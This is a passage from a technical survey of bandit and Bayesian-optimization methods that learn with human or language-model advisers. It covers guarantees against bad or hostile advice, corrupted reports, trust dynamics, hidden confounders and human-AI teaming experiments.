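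Xu and colleagues tested COBOL on standard test functions with simulated experts, and on battery design with human experts. The basic simulated expert rejects the best design about 5% of the time and the worst about 95% of the time. They report that COBOL beat existing methods and remained robust when the accuracy of the experts' answers varied.

### A language model as the adviser

*LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the expert with a language model, which suggests a design based on a description of the problem and the results so far. LLINBO has three ways of handling the suggestion.

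**Transient** uses a schedule in which the learner tries its own choice in trial t with probability p_t, and the language model's suggestion otherwise. In most of their tests, Chang and colleagues set p_t to t²/T, or to 1 once t² exceeds T. With a budget of T = 30 trials, the chance of following the language model falls from 97% in the first trial to 17% in the fifth, and is zero from the sixth on. On average, the language model chooses about 3 of the 30 designs. As in πBO, the schedule is the same for good and bad advisers, but it limits how many trials a bad one can waste.

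**Justify** tests each suggestion. The learner accepts a suggested design x if

UCB(x) > (highest UCB of any design) − ψ_t

where the tolerance ψ_t shrinks over time. In the temperature example with β = 1, the highest UCB after the first trial is 1.41. If the language model suggests 230 °C, where the UCB is 1.01, the shortfall is 0.40. With ψ_t = 1/t the learner would accept this in the second trial, when the tolerance is 0.50. It would refuse a suggestion with the same shortfall in the third, when the tolerance is 0.33.

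The proof is shorter than HR-Bandit's. As before, if the intervals hold, the best design's true value is at most the highest UCB, which here is less than UCB(x) + ψ_t. The true value of x is at least UCB(x) − 2βσ(x), so

loss < 2βσ(x) + ψ_t

Trying x makes the first term smaller. The learner needs no width test, because the uncertainty of its own choice does not appear in the bound. A bad adviser adds the sum of the tolerances to the regret bound, whereas in HR-Bandit a bad adviser multiplies the whole bound by 1 + ζ. With tolerances ψ_t = ψ₀/t, the sum is about 4ψ₀ over 30 trials and 10ψ₀ over 10,000.

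The two rules can make opposite decisions about the same proposals. In the earlier example of three proposals, the learner's own choice had an interval from 0.40 to 0.80. HR-Bandit accepted proposal A (0.20 to 0.50) and refused proposal C (0.50 to 0.60). With a tolerance of 0.25, Justify would accept C and refuse A.

**Constrained** treats the suggestion as a hint about where good designs are. The learner draws random values for the suggested design from its model and keeps those higher than its best current estimate for any design. For each value it keeps, it produces a model with that value added to the data as an imaginary result. It then uses the average of these models to choose the next trial. If no value is high enough, it ignores the suggestion.

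The number of draws strongly affects whether the learner acts on a suggestion. Chang and colleagues use 10,000/t² draws in trial t, rounded up, which gives 100 in trial 10 and 12 in trial 30. Suppose the suggested design's estimate is two standard deviations below the best current one, so that a single draw has a 2.3% chance of being high enough. At least one draw is then practically certain to be high enough in trial 1, which has 10,000 draws, but the probability falls to 90% in trial 10 and 24% in trial 30. The learner therefore acts on almost any early suggestion, including one that its own model predicts will perform poorly.

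Chang and colleagues prove a no-harm theorem for all three. The language model may be as bad as possible, provided its suggestion for a trial doesn't depend on that trial's result. With probability at least 1 − δ:

- Transient has regret of order B√T + β_T√(Tγ_T), if the expected number of trials given to the language model is at most of order √T. B limits how large and how irregular the unknown function can be.
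- Justify has regret of order √T + β_T√(Tγ_T), if the tolerances add up to at most of order √T.
- Constrained has regret of the same order up to logarithmic factors, if the number of draws stays below a fixed limit and the learner uses a larger β.

The term β_T√(Tγ_T) is the bound without a language model. It is of order γ_T√T, because β_T grows like √γ_T. Chang and colleagues used a different formula for β in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those experiments.

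Those experiments covered six standard test functions with two to six variables and a budget of ten trials per variable, and several tuning problems with half that budget. Each method had ten runs. The language model alone made little progress. The LLINBO variants took an early lead over ordinary Bayesian optimization on almost every problem, but the lead gradually shrank. They began with designs suggested by the language model, while ordinary Bayesian optimization began with random ones, which may explain part of the lead. The main tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is several generations old, so the weak results of the language model alone may not hold for current models.

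In a stress test on functions with six to eight variables, Chang and colleagues replaced the language model's suggestions with random ones. Transient and Constrained continued to improve and generally did better than random search. An adversary could do more harm than random suggestions by steering the learner towards designs that look promising but aren't.

Finally, they used a real 3D printer, adjusting five settings such as nozzle temperature to reduce the thin strands of plastic that the nozzle leaves between parts of an object. Each print took several hours, so each method got one run of ten prints. Of their own methods, they tested only Transient, with p_t = 1 − 1/t. Transient had almost eliminated the strands by the last print. Ordinary Bayesian optimization reduced them less, and the methods that relied on the language model alone showed no downward trend in the amount of stranding.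 With only one run per method, the ranking could be due to luck.

### Choosing what to ask

Asking an expert also has a cost. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) lets the learner choose before each step between running an experiment and asking the expert which of two designs is better. The learner estimates how much each option would raise the expected value of the design it finally recommends, divides this by the option's cost, and takes the option with the higher ratio. Suppose an experiment costs 5 units and would raise that value by an estimated 0.10, while a question costs 1 unit and would raise it by an estimated 0.03. The ratios are 0.02 and 0.03, so the learner asks the expert.

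The answers go into the same model as the experimental results. The learner assumes that the expert prefers design x to x′ with probability

Φ((f(x) − f(x′)) / (√2 × s))

where f is the true value, s measures how unreliable the expert is, and Φ is the cumulative probability of a bell curve. With s = 0.1 and a true difference of 0.1, the expert is right 76% of the time. The learner estimates s from the data, so it can find out during the search that the expert is unreliable.

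Haltia and colleagues tested this with simulated experts and a budget of 150 units, enough for 30 experiments. On a function with six variables, the learner used about 30% of the budget to ask roughly 45 questions and the rest to run roughly 21 experiments. Questions used 95% of the first quarter of the budget and 4% of the last quarter. The recommended design reached 98.6% of the best possible value on average. When they made the expert much less reliable (s = 1), questions used 31% of the first quarter. When they made each question use twice as much of the budget as an experiment, the learner asked none.

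This produces the same pattern as a fading schedule, with more advice early and less later, but the learner sets the timing from costs and data. It also did much better than CoExBO, which can ask 50 or 100 questions before the first trial. At these prices, those questions cost as much as 10 or 20 experiments, and CoExBO did not recover that cost within the budget.

The formula for the expert's answers assumes that the expert is always at least as likely to prefer the better design as the worse one. If an expert consistently favours worse designs, the learner can at best treat the answers as noise. Haltia and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may misunderstand the problem, but leave this case to future work.

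*Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties* (A V, Shilton and colleagues, 2024) addresses mistaken experts more directly. The expert compares designs on properties that nobody measures, such as how well a shield's outer plate shatters debris. The learner fits one model that uses these comparisons and another that ignores them, and for each trial it uses whichever predicts the data better. Unlike a schedule, this can keep a good expert's advice and drop a bad one's. With only a few results, though, both models may fit about equally well.

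In another approach, by Savage and del Rio Chanona, the learner proposes several high-scoring designs that differ clearly from one another, and the expert selects one. The worst an adversarial expert can do is select the least promising of these designs. Their simulations included experts with perfect knowledge, experts with no knowledge and hostile experts. The expert with no knowledge did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimization.

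*A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows an expert a dashboard of candidate designs, plotting predicted performance against uncertainty. The expert can set requirements, such as a minimum yield, and the system removes every design that doesn't meet them. In a simulated cell culture with eight variables, the system beat ordinary Bayesian optimization when the expert had perfect knowledge. Stricker and colleagues stress that its purpose is to let experts bring in considerations that are hard to write into a formula, not to outperform ordinary Bayesian optimization.

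### What can a guarantee promise for 30 trials?

An algorithm with the same long-run rate as ordinary Bayesian optimization can still harm a laboratory that can run only 30 trials. The algorithm could follow a hostile expert for the first 30 trials and then ignore the expert forever without worsening its long-run rate. The laboratory would have used all its trials on the hostile expert's designs.

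The bounds are also far too loose at this scale. For four variables and the kernel from the temperature example, COBOL's regret bound is of order √n × (log n)⁵. Ignoring constants, this allows an average loss of 83 per trial after 30 trials, although no trial can lose more than 1. The bound on average loss falls below 1 only after about 3 × 10¹⁵ trials. The corresponding limit on questions to the expert is of order (log T)¹⁵, or about 94 million for the first 30 rounds. The regret bound for ordinary Bayesian optimization is also too loose, so a laboratory can't rely much on a proof that an expert leaves the bound's order unchanged.

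A limit on how many trials the adviser controls is a more useful guarantee for a short search. In BO-Muse, the machine chooses 15 of 30 designs even if the human is hostile, and in Transient it chooses about 27 on average. These figures hold from the first trial and don't depend on unknown constants.

A strict limit of this kind also sacrifices less benefit here than it would in a clinic. A clinic must follow a skilled doctor's advice for every patient to get the full benefit, but a laboratory needs to find a good design only once. Suppose each of an expert's suggestions independently has a 50% chance of being excellent. If the learner tries three, there is an 88% chance that at least one is excellent. If all three are bad, the laboratory still has 27 trials left.

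## What if the human reports false results, disobeys, or knows something the learner cannot see?

HR-Bandit's robustness guarantee holds whatever the human proposes, but it assumes that the learner sees the true result of each treatment, that the patient receives the treatment the learner chose, and that the doctor's proposal does not depend on information hidden from the learner about how the patient will do. In a clinic, the doctor often records the result, gives the treatment and examines the patient in person, so any of these assumptions can fail.

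### A few false reports

Suppose treatments A and B work for 70% and 50% of patients, and the doctor records every result on A as a failure. As in earlier examples, let the width be √(3.8/n) and let B's average equal its true mean. After 15 patients, A's average is 0 and its UCB is about 0.50, while B's UCB stays above 0.50, so the learner gives A to only about 15 of the first 10,000 patients. About ten of those 15 recover, so about ten false reports lead to almost 2,000 fewer expected successes. HR-Bandit's two tests don't help, because they use the same false records.

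*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) measures this kind of interference by its total corruption C, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the adversary makes to any action's reward in that round. If results are 0 or 1, each false report adds 1 to C.

The simplest defence is to widen the intervals. False reports that change the results by a total of C can shift the average of n results by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to the width. With C = 10 in the example, the extra width cancels the doctor's lies, and A's UCB never falls below 0.70. The learner then gives B to at most about 180 patients and loses about 36 expected successes. If the doctor uses the ten lies to make B look better instead, the limit rises to about 260 patients and the loss to 51 expected successes.

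The learner needs to know an upper limit on C in advance, and it has to use the wider intervals even if the doctor is honest. With ordinary intervals and an honest doctor, at most 95 patients would get B.

### Learners of different speeds

To do better when the doctor is honest, Lykouris and colleagues run two learners side by side. Each tries its remaining treatments in turn and drops a treatment when its interval lies entirely below another's. The fast learner uses ordinary intervals. The slow learner treats only one patient in C, picked at random, so on average only one of C lies reaches it, and its intervals need only a little extra width. When the slow learner drops a treatment, the fast one must drop it too. If this leaves the fast learner with no treatments, it uses one that the slow learner has kept.

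The table compares the methods for A and B with C = 100. It leaves out the slow learner's extra width and assumes that only the lies make the averages differ from the true means.

| Method | Loss with an honest doctor | Loss with 100 false reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary elimination | 76 | 0.2 per patient, without end |
| Intervals widened for C = 100 | 367 | Up to about 490 |
| Fast and slow learners | About 150 | Up to about 15,000 |

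The slow learner needs 380 patients on each treatment to drop B. It gets only one patient in 100, so this takes 76,000 patients. If the lies have already made the fast learner drop A, nearly everyone gets B until the slow learner drops it. The pair of learners is therefore better for a clinic that expects honest reports but wants some protection, and wider intervals are better for one that expects lies.

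If C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues use about log T learners, each of which treats about half as many patients as the one before. Ignoring logarithms, each worse action then adds regret of order KC/g, where K is the number of actions and g is the reward gap. They also prove that any algorithm whose regret grows only like log T when reports are honest must have regret of order C on some problems when reports are corrupted. Some dependence on C is unavoidable. Suppose one treatment always works, the other never does, and the doctor makes them look identical for the first C patients. The learner can only guess between them, so it loses C/2 on average.

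So regret stays sublinear if C grows slowly enough, but the guarantee is useless if a fixed share of reports is false. This guarantee can be too pessimistic about honest mistakes. If a clerk accidentally swaps success and failure in a random 5% of records, the apparent success rates are 68% and 50%, and the learner still finds the better treatment. But if a doctor who dislikes A records three in ten of its successes as failures, A appears to work for 49% of patients. No algorithm with only these records can distinguish this clinic from one where A really works for 49%.

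The slow learner's protection also requires the adversary to choose the false rewards before knowing which treatment the learner will draw, but a doctor who fills in the record afterwards already knows the treatment. Once the fast learner has dropped A, any patient on A must have been assigned by the slow learner, so the doctor can falsify only those patients' results. Wider intervals still work against this doctor, because the limit of C/n doesn't depend on when the lies occur. A clinic could also have someone other than the adviser record the results.

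### Feedback that improves with practice

An honest human may give poor feedback at first and better feedback later. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, ask whether such a person is easier to learn from than an adversary. In their model the learner shows the human two options, and the human says which is better. The human's error in judging the difference in round t is at most

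C_κ × t^(ρ−1)

where C_κ is a constant and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the human improves. With C_κ = 1, the limits are:

| ρ | Error in round 100 | Error in round 10,000 | Total over 10,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | About 200 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.10 | About 1,330 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

For options described by d numbers, they prove that in the worst case regret is at least of order

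d × max(√T, T^ρ)

even if the learner knows ρ. Earlier research found the same order for adversaries who can spread the same total error over the rounds as they like. Cheng and colleagues conclude that learning from a person who improves may be no easier, though the earlier results cover somewhat different problems.

A one-dimensional version of the argument shows where T^ρ comes from. An action is a number a between −β and β with a true value of θa − a²/2, where θ is either β or −β. The best action is θ. Suppose the human's error is always −θa. The learner then sees −a²/2 in both cases and can't tell which value θ has. Whatever it plays, its loss averaged over the two cases is at least β²/2 per round. The error never exceeds β², so setting β² = C_κT^(ρ−1) keeps the error within the limit in every round. The total loss is then at least C_κT^ρ/2, or 500 for C_κ = 1, ρ = 0.75 and 10,000 rounds.

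A single error per round has to hide all d features at once, so the argument gives T^ρ without the factor d. The proof seems to get that factor by allowing the human a full-sized error for each feature separately.

Cheng and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors if it is given ρ. It moves towards the options the human prefers, and takes smaller steps when ρ is larger so that early errors don't push it too far. If ρ is unknown, someone has to choose how cautious the algorithm should be. Ignoring constants, one setting has regret of about 1,000 over a million rounds with perfect feedback and keeps regret sublinear for ρ below 0.75. A more cautious setting keeps regret sublinear for ρ below 0.875, but on some problems its regret exceeds 30,000 even with perfect feedback.

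### Treatments that change after the choice

A true result may be recorded under the wrong treatment. If the learner chooses A but the pharmacy dispenses B without telling it, the learner records B's result under A. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) shows that an adversary who makes such swaps can get an ordinary optimistic learner to choose a poor action almost every time, using a number of swaps that grows only like log T.

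Their defence requires a known limit on the number of swaps, which they call A. To avoid confusion with treatment A, write M for this limit. A swap replaces one genuine reward with another, so it can change an action's expected reward by at most the gap between the best and worst actions. After n trials of an action, swaps can therefore have shifted its average by at most

(M/n) × (gap between the best and worst actions)

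The learner adds this amount to the action's UCB. The gap is unknown, so the learner first plays every action 2M times. The swaps can then shrink the observed gap by at most half, so doubling the largest observed difference, with an allowance for chance, gives a safe upper limit on the gap.

Suppose M = 50 and treatments A and B work for 70% and 50% of patients. The learner assigns each treatment to 100 patients, but the pharmacy gives B to 50 of the patients assigned A. Ignoring chance, A appears to work for 60%. The observed difference is 0.1, and doubling it gives the true gap of 0.2. The correction for A is (50/100) × 0.2 = 0.1, which brings its estimate back to 70%. If the learner instead assigns A to 1,000 patients and the pharmacy still swaps 50, the correction is only about 0.02.

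Liu and Lai prove that regret is of order max(log T, M) when the gaps between the actions are fixed. The swaps don't change the order of the regret if M grows no faster than log T; otherwise, they add a loss proportional to M.

The initial trials add a lot of regret if M is large. In one simulation, the learner had ten actions and a limit of 3,000 swaps, and the adversary could make 2,000. Over ten million rounds, the learner chose the best action almost as often as an ordinary learner without an adversary. But it spent the first 60,000 rounds trying all the actions equally, which adds about 27,000 to the regret even if nobody interferes. Such a trial period would be impractical in a clinic.

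If the record shows which treatment the patient received, the learner can credit the result to that treatment. But this doesn't restore HR-Bandit's guarantee. If the doctor always gives a familiar but worse treatment instead of the learner's choice U, U's interval never narrows and the learner keeps choosing U. The width test prevents this only when the learner makes the final decision.

### Keeping the doctor's trust

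Doctors may be more willing to follow a learner whose earlier recommendations made sense to them. Cai and Zhang (2024), in *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits*, model a human who follows each recommendation with a probability equal to their current trust, and otherwise acts on their own judgement. The human has a set of actions that they consider reasonable, which the learner doesn't know. After n recommendations, of which k were in this set, trust is

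(1 + k) / (2 + n)

It starts at 50%. If two of the first eight recommendations seem reasonable to a doctor, it falls to 30%. After 100 recommendations that all seem unreasonable, it is below 1%, and the learner then needs 100 reasonable ones to bring it back to 50%.

An optimistic learner does badly with such a doctor because it recommends unfamiliar treatments, which lowers the doctor's trust. The doctor then refuses them, so they stay unfamiliar and the learner recommends them again. Cai and Zhang construct a problem in which this learner's regret is at least of order T/√(log T), which is almost linear. Trust falls close to zero, and the doctor then chooses nearly every treatment by habit.

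Their remedy first finds out which actions the human trusts. The learner recommends one action many times in a row and checks whether the human follows more often in the second half of these rounds than in the first. If so, the action is probably in the trusted set. After testing every action this way, the learner makes optimistic choices from the trusted set only, so each recommendation raises trust further. Regret is at most of order

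√(KT log T) + K⁴ log² T

The first term is close to the best possible even for a human who always obeys. The second term comes from finding the trusted set. With two treatments and 10,000 patients, the learner uses the first 8,842 patients to find it. With ten treatments, the learner needs about ten million patients before it can start the second stage. Cai and Zhang leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the second term.

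They also assume that the trusted set contains a best action. If the doctor distrusts the best treatment because of an outdated guideline, the learner drops it in the first stage and never recommends it again. In the model, the doctor's trust doesn't depend on whether patients recover, so good results can't change it.

### When the doctor sees more than the learner

Records of who received a treatment can mislead even if they are accurate. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) gives the example of rich patients who always take a treatment and are generally healthier, while poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. Suppose the treatment does nothing, and 80% of rich patients and 50% of poor ones recover anyway. If half of all patients are rich and doctors prescribe the treatment to half of the poor, 70% of those who take it recover, compared with 50% of those who don't. Recording who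 followed instructions can help, because a patient who takes the treatment without a prescription must be rich.

A doctor's proposals can have the same effect. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are strong and half are frail. The doctor can see this during the examination, but the learner's data don't include it. The treatments' success rates are:

| | Strong patients | Frail patients | All patients |
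| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 50% | 55% |

A learner working alone can estimate the averages correctly. Its choices don't depend on who is frail, so frailty acts like random noise. The learner eventually finds that A works for 60% and B for 55%, and it gives everyone A.

Suppose a good doctor proposes A for strong patients and B for frail ones, which gives a success rate of 70%. While HR-Bandit accepts these proposals, it records a 90% success rate for A and 50% for B. With the usual width of √(3.8/n), the intervals for A and B stop overlapping after about 95 patients on each treatment. The learner then starts to reject B for frail patients because B looks worse than A.

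Those refusals lower A's average, so the intervals sometimes overlap again and the learner accepts a few more proposals. Even if the learner asks about every patient, it gives A to about half of the frail patients among the first 1,000 and nine in ten among the first 10,000. By then, the expected number of successes is about 910 lower than if the learner had always obeyed the doctor. This doesn't violate the robustness guarantee, which compares the learner only with the best choice based on the recorded features.

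Another doctor can break the guarantee while reporting every result truthfully. Suppose this doctor regards A as a last resort, and proposes it for frail patients and B for strong ones. The recorded success rates are then 30% for A and 60% for B. The learner settles on B, and A's average stays at 30% because only frail patients receive it. From then on, the clinic loses at least 0.05 per patient on average compared with giving everyone A, so regret is linear.

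The proof fails because it requires the random error in each result to average to zero, given everything that determined the choice. A strong patient on A does 0.30 better than A's overall average. When the doctor's proposals depend on which patients are strong, these errors don't cancel out, and more data only narrow the learner's uncertainty around the wrong value.

Hidden differences are less serious if they affect all treatments equally. *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits* (2018) studies a hidden term that raises or lowers every action's reward by the same amount. If frail patients did 0.3 worse on both treatments, the same treatment would be best for everyone, and the doctor's knowing who is frail would not improve the choice.

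Old records that have this problem can also still be useful to a clinic. *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data* (Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) shows that a linear bandit can use a large set of them as partial information and learn faster than it would from scratch.

### Treating the proposal as a symptom

The doctor's proposal contains information about the patient that the learner can use. In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022), the learner treats the human's intended action as an extra feature. In the example, it would group patients by whether the doctor proposed A or B and keep separate records for each group. It must also try both treatments in each group.

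With the good doctor, the learner finds that whichever of A and B the doctor proposes works best. With the last-resort doctor, it finds the opposite and does the reverse of what the doctor says. The success rate is 70% in both cases, because a doctor who is always wrong reveals which patients are frail just as well as one who is always right.

Zhang and Bareinboim found the same effect in a simulation where a physician chose treatments based partly on patients' mood and wealth, which were withheld from the learner for privacy reasons. Even with a complete model of how the treatments worked, the learner did no better than choosing at random. When it was also given the physician's intended treatment, it did better than every other policy, although the physician alone did worse than random. They also prove that the best policy with the human's intention as an input is never worse than the best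 one without it. If the human uses only information that the learner also has, the two policies are equally good.

Learning the better policy takes more data. With K treatments, the learner must estimate K² averages instead of K, so the regret bound for an ordinary bandit rises from order √(KT) to K√T. The method also assumes that the proposals keep the same meaning. An adversary could propose treatment A for strong patients until the learner relied on it, and then switch.

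EXP4, the algorithm from an earlier section that weights advisers by their results, can cope with this if the results are reported truthfully, because its guarantee holds even when success rates change. The clinic could give it four advisers: always A, always B, follow the doctor, and do the opposite. Over 10,000 patients, its expected number of successes would be at most about 436 below that of the best of the four. With either of the honest doctors above, it would therefore achieve at least 560 more expected successes than giving everyone A.

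### Who speaks first

In many clinics and courts, the machine recommends and the human decides. Bordt and von Luxburg (2020) study this arrangement in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*. The human may have information the machine lacks. For example, a judge who sees a computer's risk score also hears the trial, and a doctor who sees an alert also knows the patient's family medical history. In their model, the machine and the human share a goal, and both see the final action and its reward.

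The machine has N₁ possible rules for turning its data into a recommendation, and the human has N₂ rules for turning the recommendation and any private information into an action. If neither side has private information and each knows the other's rules, they can achieve regret of at most

√(2TK ln(N₁N₂))

Private information raises the worst-case regret to at least order √(TN₁), even if the human never changes their rule and there are only two actions. Opacity, where neither side knows the other's rules, has the same effect by itself. With 1,000 machine rules (N₁), one human rule, two actions and a million rounds (T), the first formula gives about 5,300, while √(TN₁) is about 32,000, ignoring its constant.

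The difference comes from how much the machine learns from one result. When the human has no private information, the machine can work out which of its 1,000 rules would have led to the same action and update all of those. If it can't work out how the human would have responded to another recommendation, it can update only the rule it used, so it has to test the rules one by one, like separate slot machines.

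Bordt and von Luxburg show that letting the human choose which machine rule to use comes close to this lower limit. They note that developers already do something similar when they build a few candidate systems from old data and test which works best with doctors. Having only ten candidates greatly reduces the testing needed.

The machine can learn faster if its best rule doesn't depend on how the human behaves. This holds when a fixed procedure sends each patient to either the doctor or the machine, or when the human's behaviour is fixed and the machine chooses between acting and deferring. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that much research on human–machine decisions makes such assumptions without stating them.

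In HR-Bandit the human makes a proposal before the learner decides, which avoids much of this difficulty. The learner can work out which action any rule based on the patient's features and the proposal would have given. The regret bound of an algorithm like EXP4 then depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm. HR-Bandit doesn't take advantage of this, because it never uses the proposal as information about the patient.

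### Knowledge that doesn't run out

Cao and colleagues study a human who has the same information as the learner and show that this human can still help. The help is temporary because the learner eventually has enough data to do without it. In the example with strong and frail patients, the doctor's private knowledge adds 0.10 expected successes per patient for as long as the clinic runs, or 1,000 in every 10,000 patients. This lasting gain may be a stronger reason to keep a doctor involved than the early help.

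HR-Bandit's rule for asking reduces this benefit because it stops asking about A once A's interval is narrow. Even with an accurate estimate of A's average, the learner can't know whether the next patient is frail. The human-effort guarantee therefore limits how often the clinic can use the doctor's extra knowledge.

Zhang and Bareinboim propose giving the learner a budget for advice and having it find the best policy within that budget. In the example, the recorded features don't show which patients are frail, so the learner can't tell whom to ask about. If it asks about a random half of the patients and gives A to the rest, its long-run success rate is 65%, halfway between the rates for ignoring the doctor and for asking every time.

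## Do the methods work in tests, and with real people?

Cao and colleagues tested HR-Bandit only in simulations. A program simulated the expert. It proposed the best treatment and changes with probability q, and random ones otherwise. In the main tests, q was 0.9, the query threshold Δ was 1, the trust parameter ζ was 3, and the limit γ on a patient's changes was 1. Each result is an average of five runs.

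### Three sets of simulated patients

The first set was synthetic. Each patient had five features, all alterable, and there were two treatments. The features, weights and noise came from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. RLinUCB, which has no expert, had sublinear regret. HR-Bandit had lower regret and asked the expert only a limited number of times.

A third method, LinUCB, is an ordinary optimistic learner that picks a treatment but can't recommend changes. Its regret grew linearly, which was inevitable because, with weights like these, the best change adds about 2.1 points per patient on average, and LinUCB loses at least that much even if it always picks the right treatment. The useful comparison for judging the expert's value is between HR-Bandit and RLinUCB.

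The second set started from real records of 100 volunteers who gave semen samples and answered questions about their health and habits. Cao and colleagues took surgery as the treatment, and alcohol, smoking and hours spent sitting as the alterable features. A normal diagnosis was worth 5 points on average and an altered one 0. Nobody knows how a volunteer who had surgery would have done without it, so they fitted a linear model to each group and used the two models as the truth. These are the fitted weights, with the best changes calculated from them by the formula for straight-line distance:

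| | With surgery | Without surgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect per unit of alcohol | −0.31 | −0.03 |
| Effect per unit of smoking | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| Effect per unit of sitting | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Best change in alcohol | −0.90 | −0.14 |
| Best change in smoking | −0.09 | −0.81 |
| Best change in sitting | −0.43 | −0.57 |
| Gain from the best changes | 0.35 | 0.21 |

HR-Bandit again had much lower regret than the other methods. From the 70th patient on, its advice concentrated on alcohol and sitting for patients with surgery and on smoking for the others. This roughly matches the weights, although they imply that patients without surgery should cut their sitting by more than those with it. Even perfect lifestyle advice adds at most 0.35 points, or 7% of the difference between a normal and an altered diagnosis.

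The third dataset came from the Infant Health and Development Program, which studied whether home visits by specialists raise the cognitive test scores of premature infants. The data contain 25 features of the infants and their parents. Cao and colleagues used the first five for simplicity, assumed that all of them could change, and fitted linear models as before. The results were similar.

The true rewards were linear in all three sets, as HR-Bandit assumes. The real records supplied plausible weights, but the experiments did not test whether a linear model describes patients well. The simulated patients also made every recommended change in full. Cao and colleagues name both as limitations.

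### A worse expert, but not a hostile one

Cao and colleagues then varied the settings. With a higher ζ, HR-Bandit used the expert more and gained more. With a higher Δ, it stopped asking sooner, which can raise regret when the expert is good. Both results are expected with a skilled expert, but they don't show the downside of a high ζ when the expert is bad.

Regret also stayed sublinear when q was lowered to 0.3. If random changes do nothing on average, a random proposal loses about 3.4 points on average on the synthetic patients. An expert with q = 0.3 therefore loses about 2.4 points per proposal, compared with about 0.3 at q = 0.9. This expert is poor, but 30% of the proposals are still exactly right, and the errors are random. Random errors help the learner a little, because they give it data on both treatments and many different changes.

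None of the simulated experts chose proposals to do harm, so only the proof supports HR-Bandit's robustness against a hostile doctor. Cao and colleagues compared HR-Bandit with the two learners but not with a clinic that always follows the expert. At q = 0.9, such a clinic would lose about 0.3 points per patient, which might be hard to beat over a short run.

The simulated expert's q stays the same from the first patient to the last, whatever the learner did with earlier proposals. People in bandit experiments don't choose like this. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (Reverdy, 2013) found that a noisy version of an optimistic learning algorithm describes their choices well. Someone who chooses as that algorithm does makes different mistakes early on than later.

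### People who get suggestions from an algorithm

In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied people who were learning a bandit problem at the same time as the algorithm advising them. They recruited 52 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant played six slot machines, with payouts from 0 to 4, for 30 pulls alone and 30 pulls with each of four advisers. Before each pull, they named a machine, saw the adviser's suggestion, and then chose freely. These roles are the reverse of those in HR-Bandit, where the human advises and the algorithm chooses.

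Two of the advisers were optimistic: the standard UCB algorithm, and a "horizon-aware" version whose bonus for unfamiliar machines shrinks to zero by the last pull. The other two suggested the machine with the best average so far, except that they suggested a random one 10% or 90% of the time. Participants rated each adviser afterwards, with higher numbers for stronger agreement:

| Adviser | Its regret when playing alone | "I trusted the agent" | "I followed the agent's advice" |
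| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon-aware UCB | 22 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| UCB | 23 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Best average, 10% random | 36 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Best average, 90% random | 40 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

People playing alone had a regret of 23. Only teams with the horizon-aware adviser had less regret than that, and they also had less than the adviser playing alone. Teams with ordinary UCB had about 6 points more regret than teams with the horizon-aware version, although the two algorithms differ by only 1 point when they play alone. The adviser with 10% random suggestions has 13 points more regret than UCB when each plays alone, but its teams had about 2 points less than UCB's, a difference that could easily be chance. Pandya and colleagues call the 6-point difference significant, but the pairwise tests they describe found significant differences only between the adviser that was 90% random and the better ones.

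So an algorithm's own regret is a poor guide to how much it helps a person. The way people used the suggestions may explain why. They switched from their first choice to the suggested machine only about 4% of the time. The suggestions changed their later choices instead. People took 5.4 pulls on average to choose a machine that the horizon-aware algorithm would have suggested when they had no advice, and fewer than 2 when they could see its suggestions.

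A doctor working beside HR-Bandit would also see what it prescribes and how the patients do. The doctor's proposals could then move towards the learner's own choices, as the participants' did. This doesn't happen with a simulated expert whose q is fixed. If it happens with a doctor, the proposal H will often match the optimistic choice U, and in those cases asking takes the doctor's time without changing the treatment.

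Pandya and colleagues also sorted the participants by how they played alone. One group of 21 tried nearly all the machines and then settled on one or two. The other 31 kept trying machines at about the same rate throughout. In the first group, 57% did best with the horizon-aware adviser, and the group's average regret with it was only 16. In the second group, 39% did best with the 10% random adviser and 16% with the horizon-aware one. This suggests people do best with an adviser that explores the way they do. But the researchers formed the groups by hand after seeing the data, and the second group's average regret was about the same with both advisers.

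### An assistant that thinks the human already knows

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when an algorithm mistakes a human who is still learning for an expert. The human suggests an action, a robot plays that action or another, and the human sees the reward. The robot sees the suggestions but not the rewards. An example would be a household robot whose owner is still finding out what they like. All of the results come from proofs and simulations.

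If the human knows the best action and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can play whatever the human has suggested most often, and its total expected regret stays finite. The same robot can fail permanently when the human is still learning. For example, the greedy learner from the first section may try a good action once, see it fail and never suggest it again. The robot then infers from the suggestion counts that the human prefers the other action, and plays that one forever.

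A robot designed for a human who is still learning can fix this. It keeps trying every action, though less and less often, whatever the human suggests. The human sees the results, so their average for each action approaches its true value. If they suggest the action with the best average more often than any other, their most frequent suggestion will eventually be the best action.

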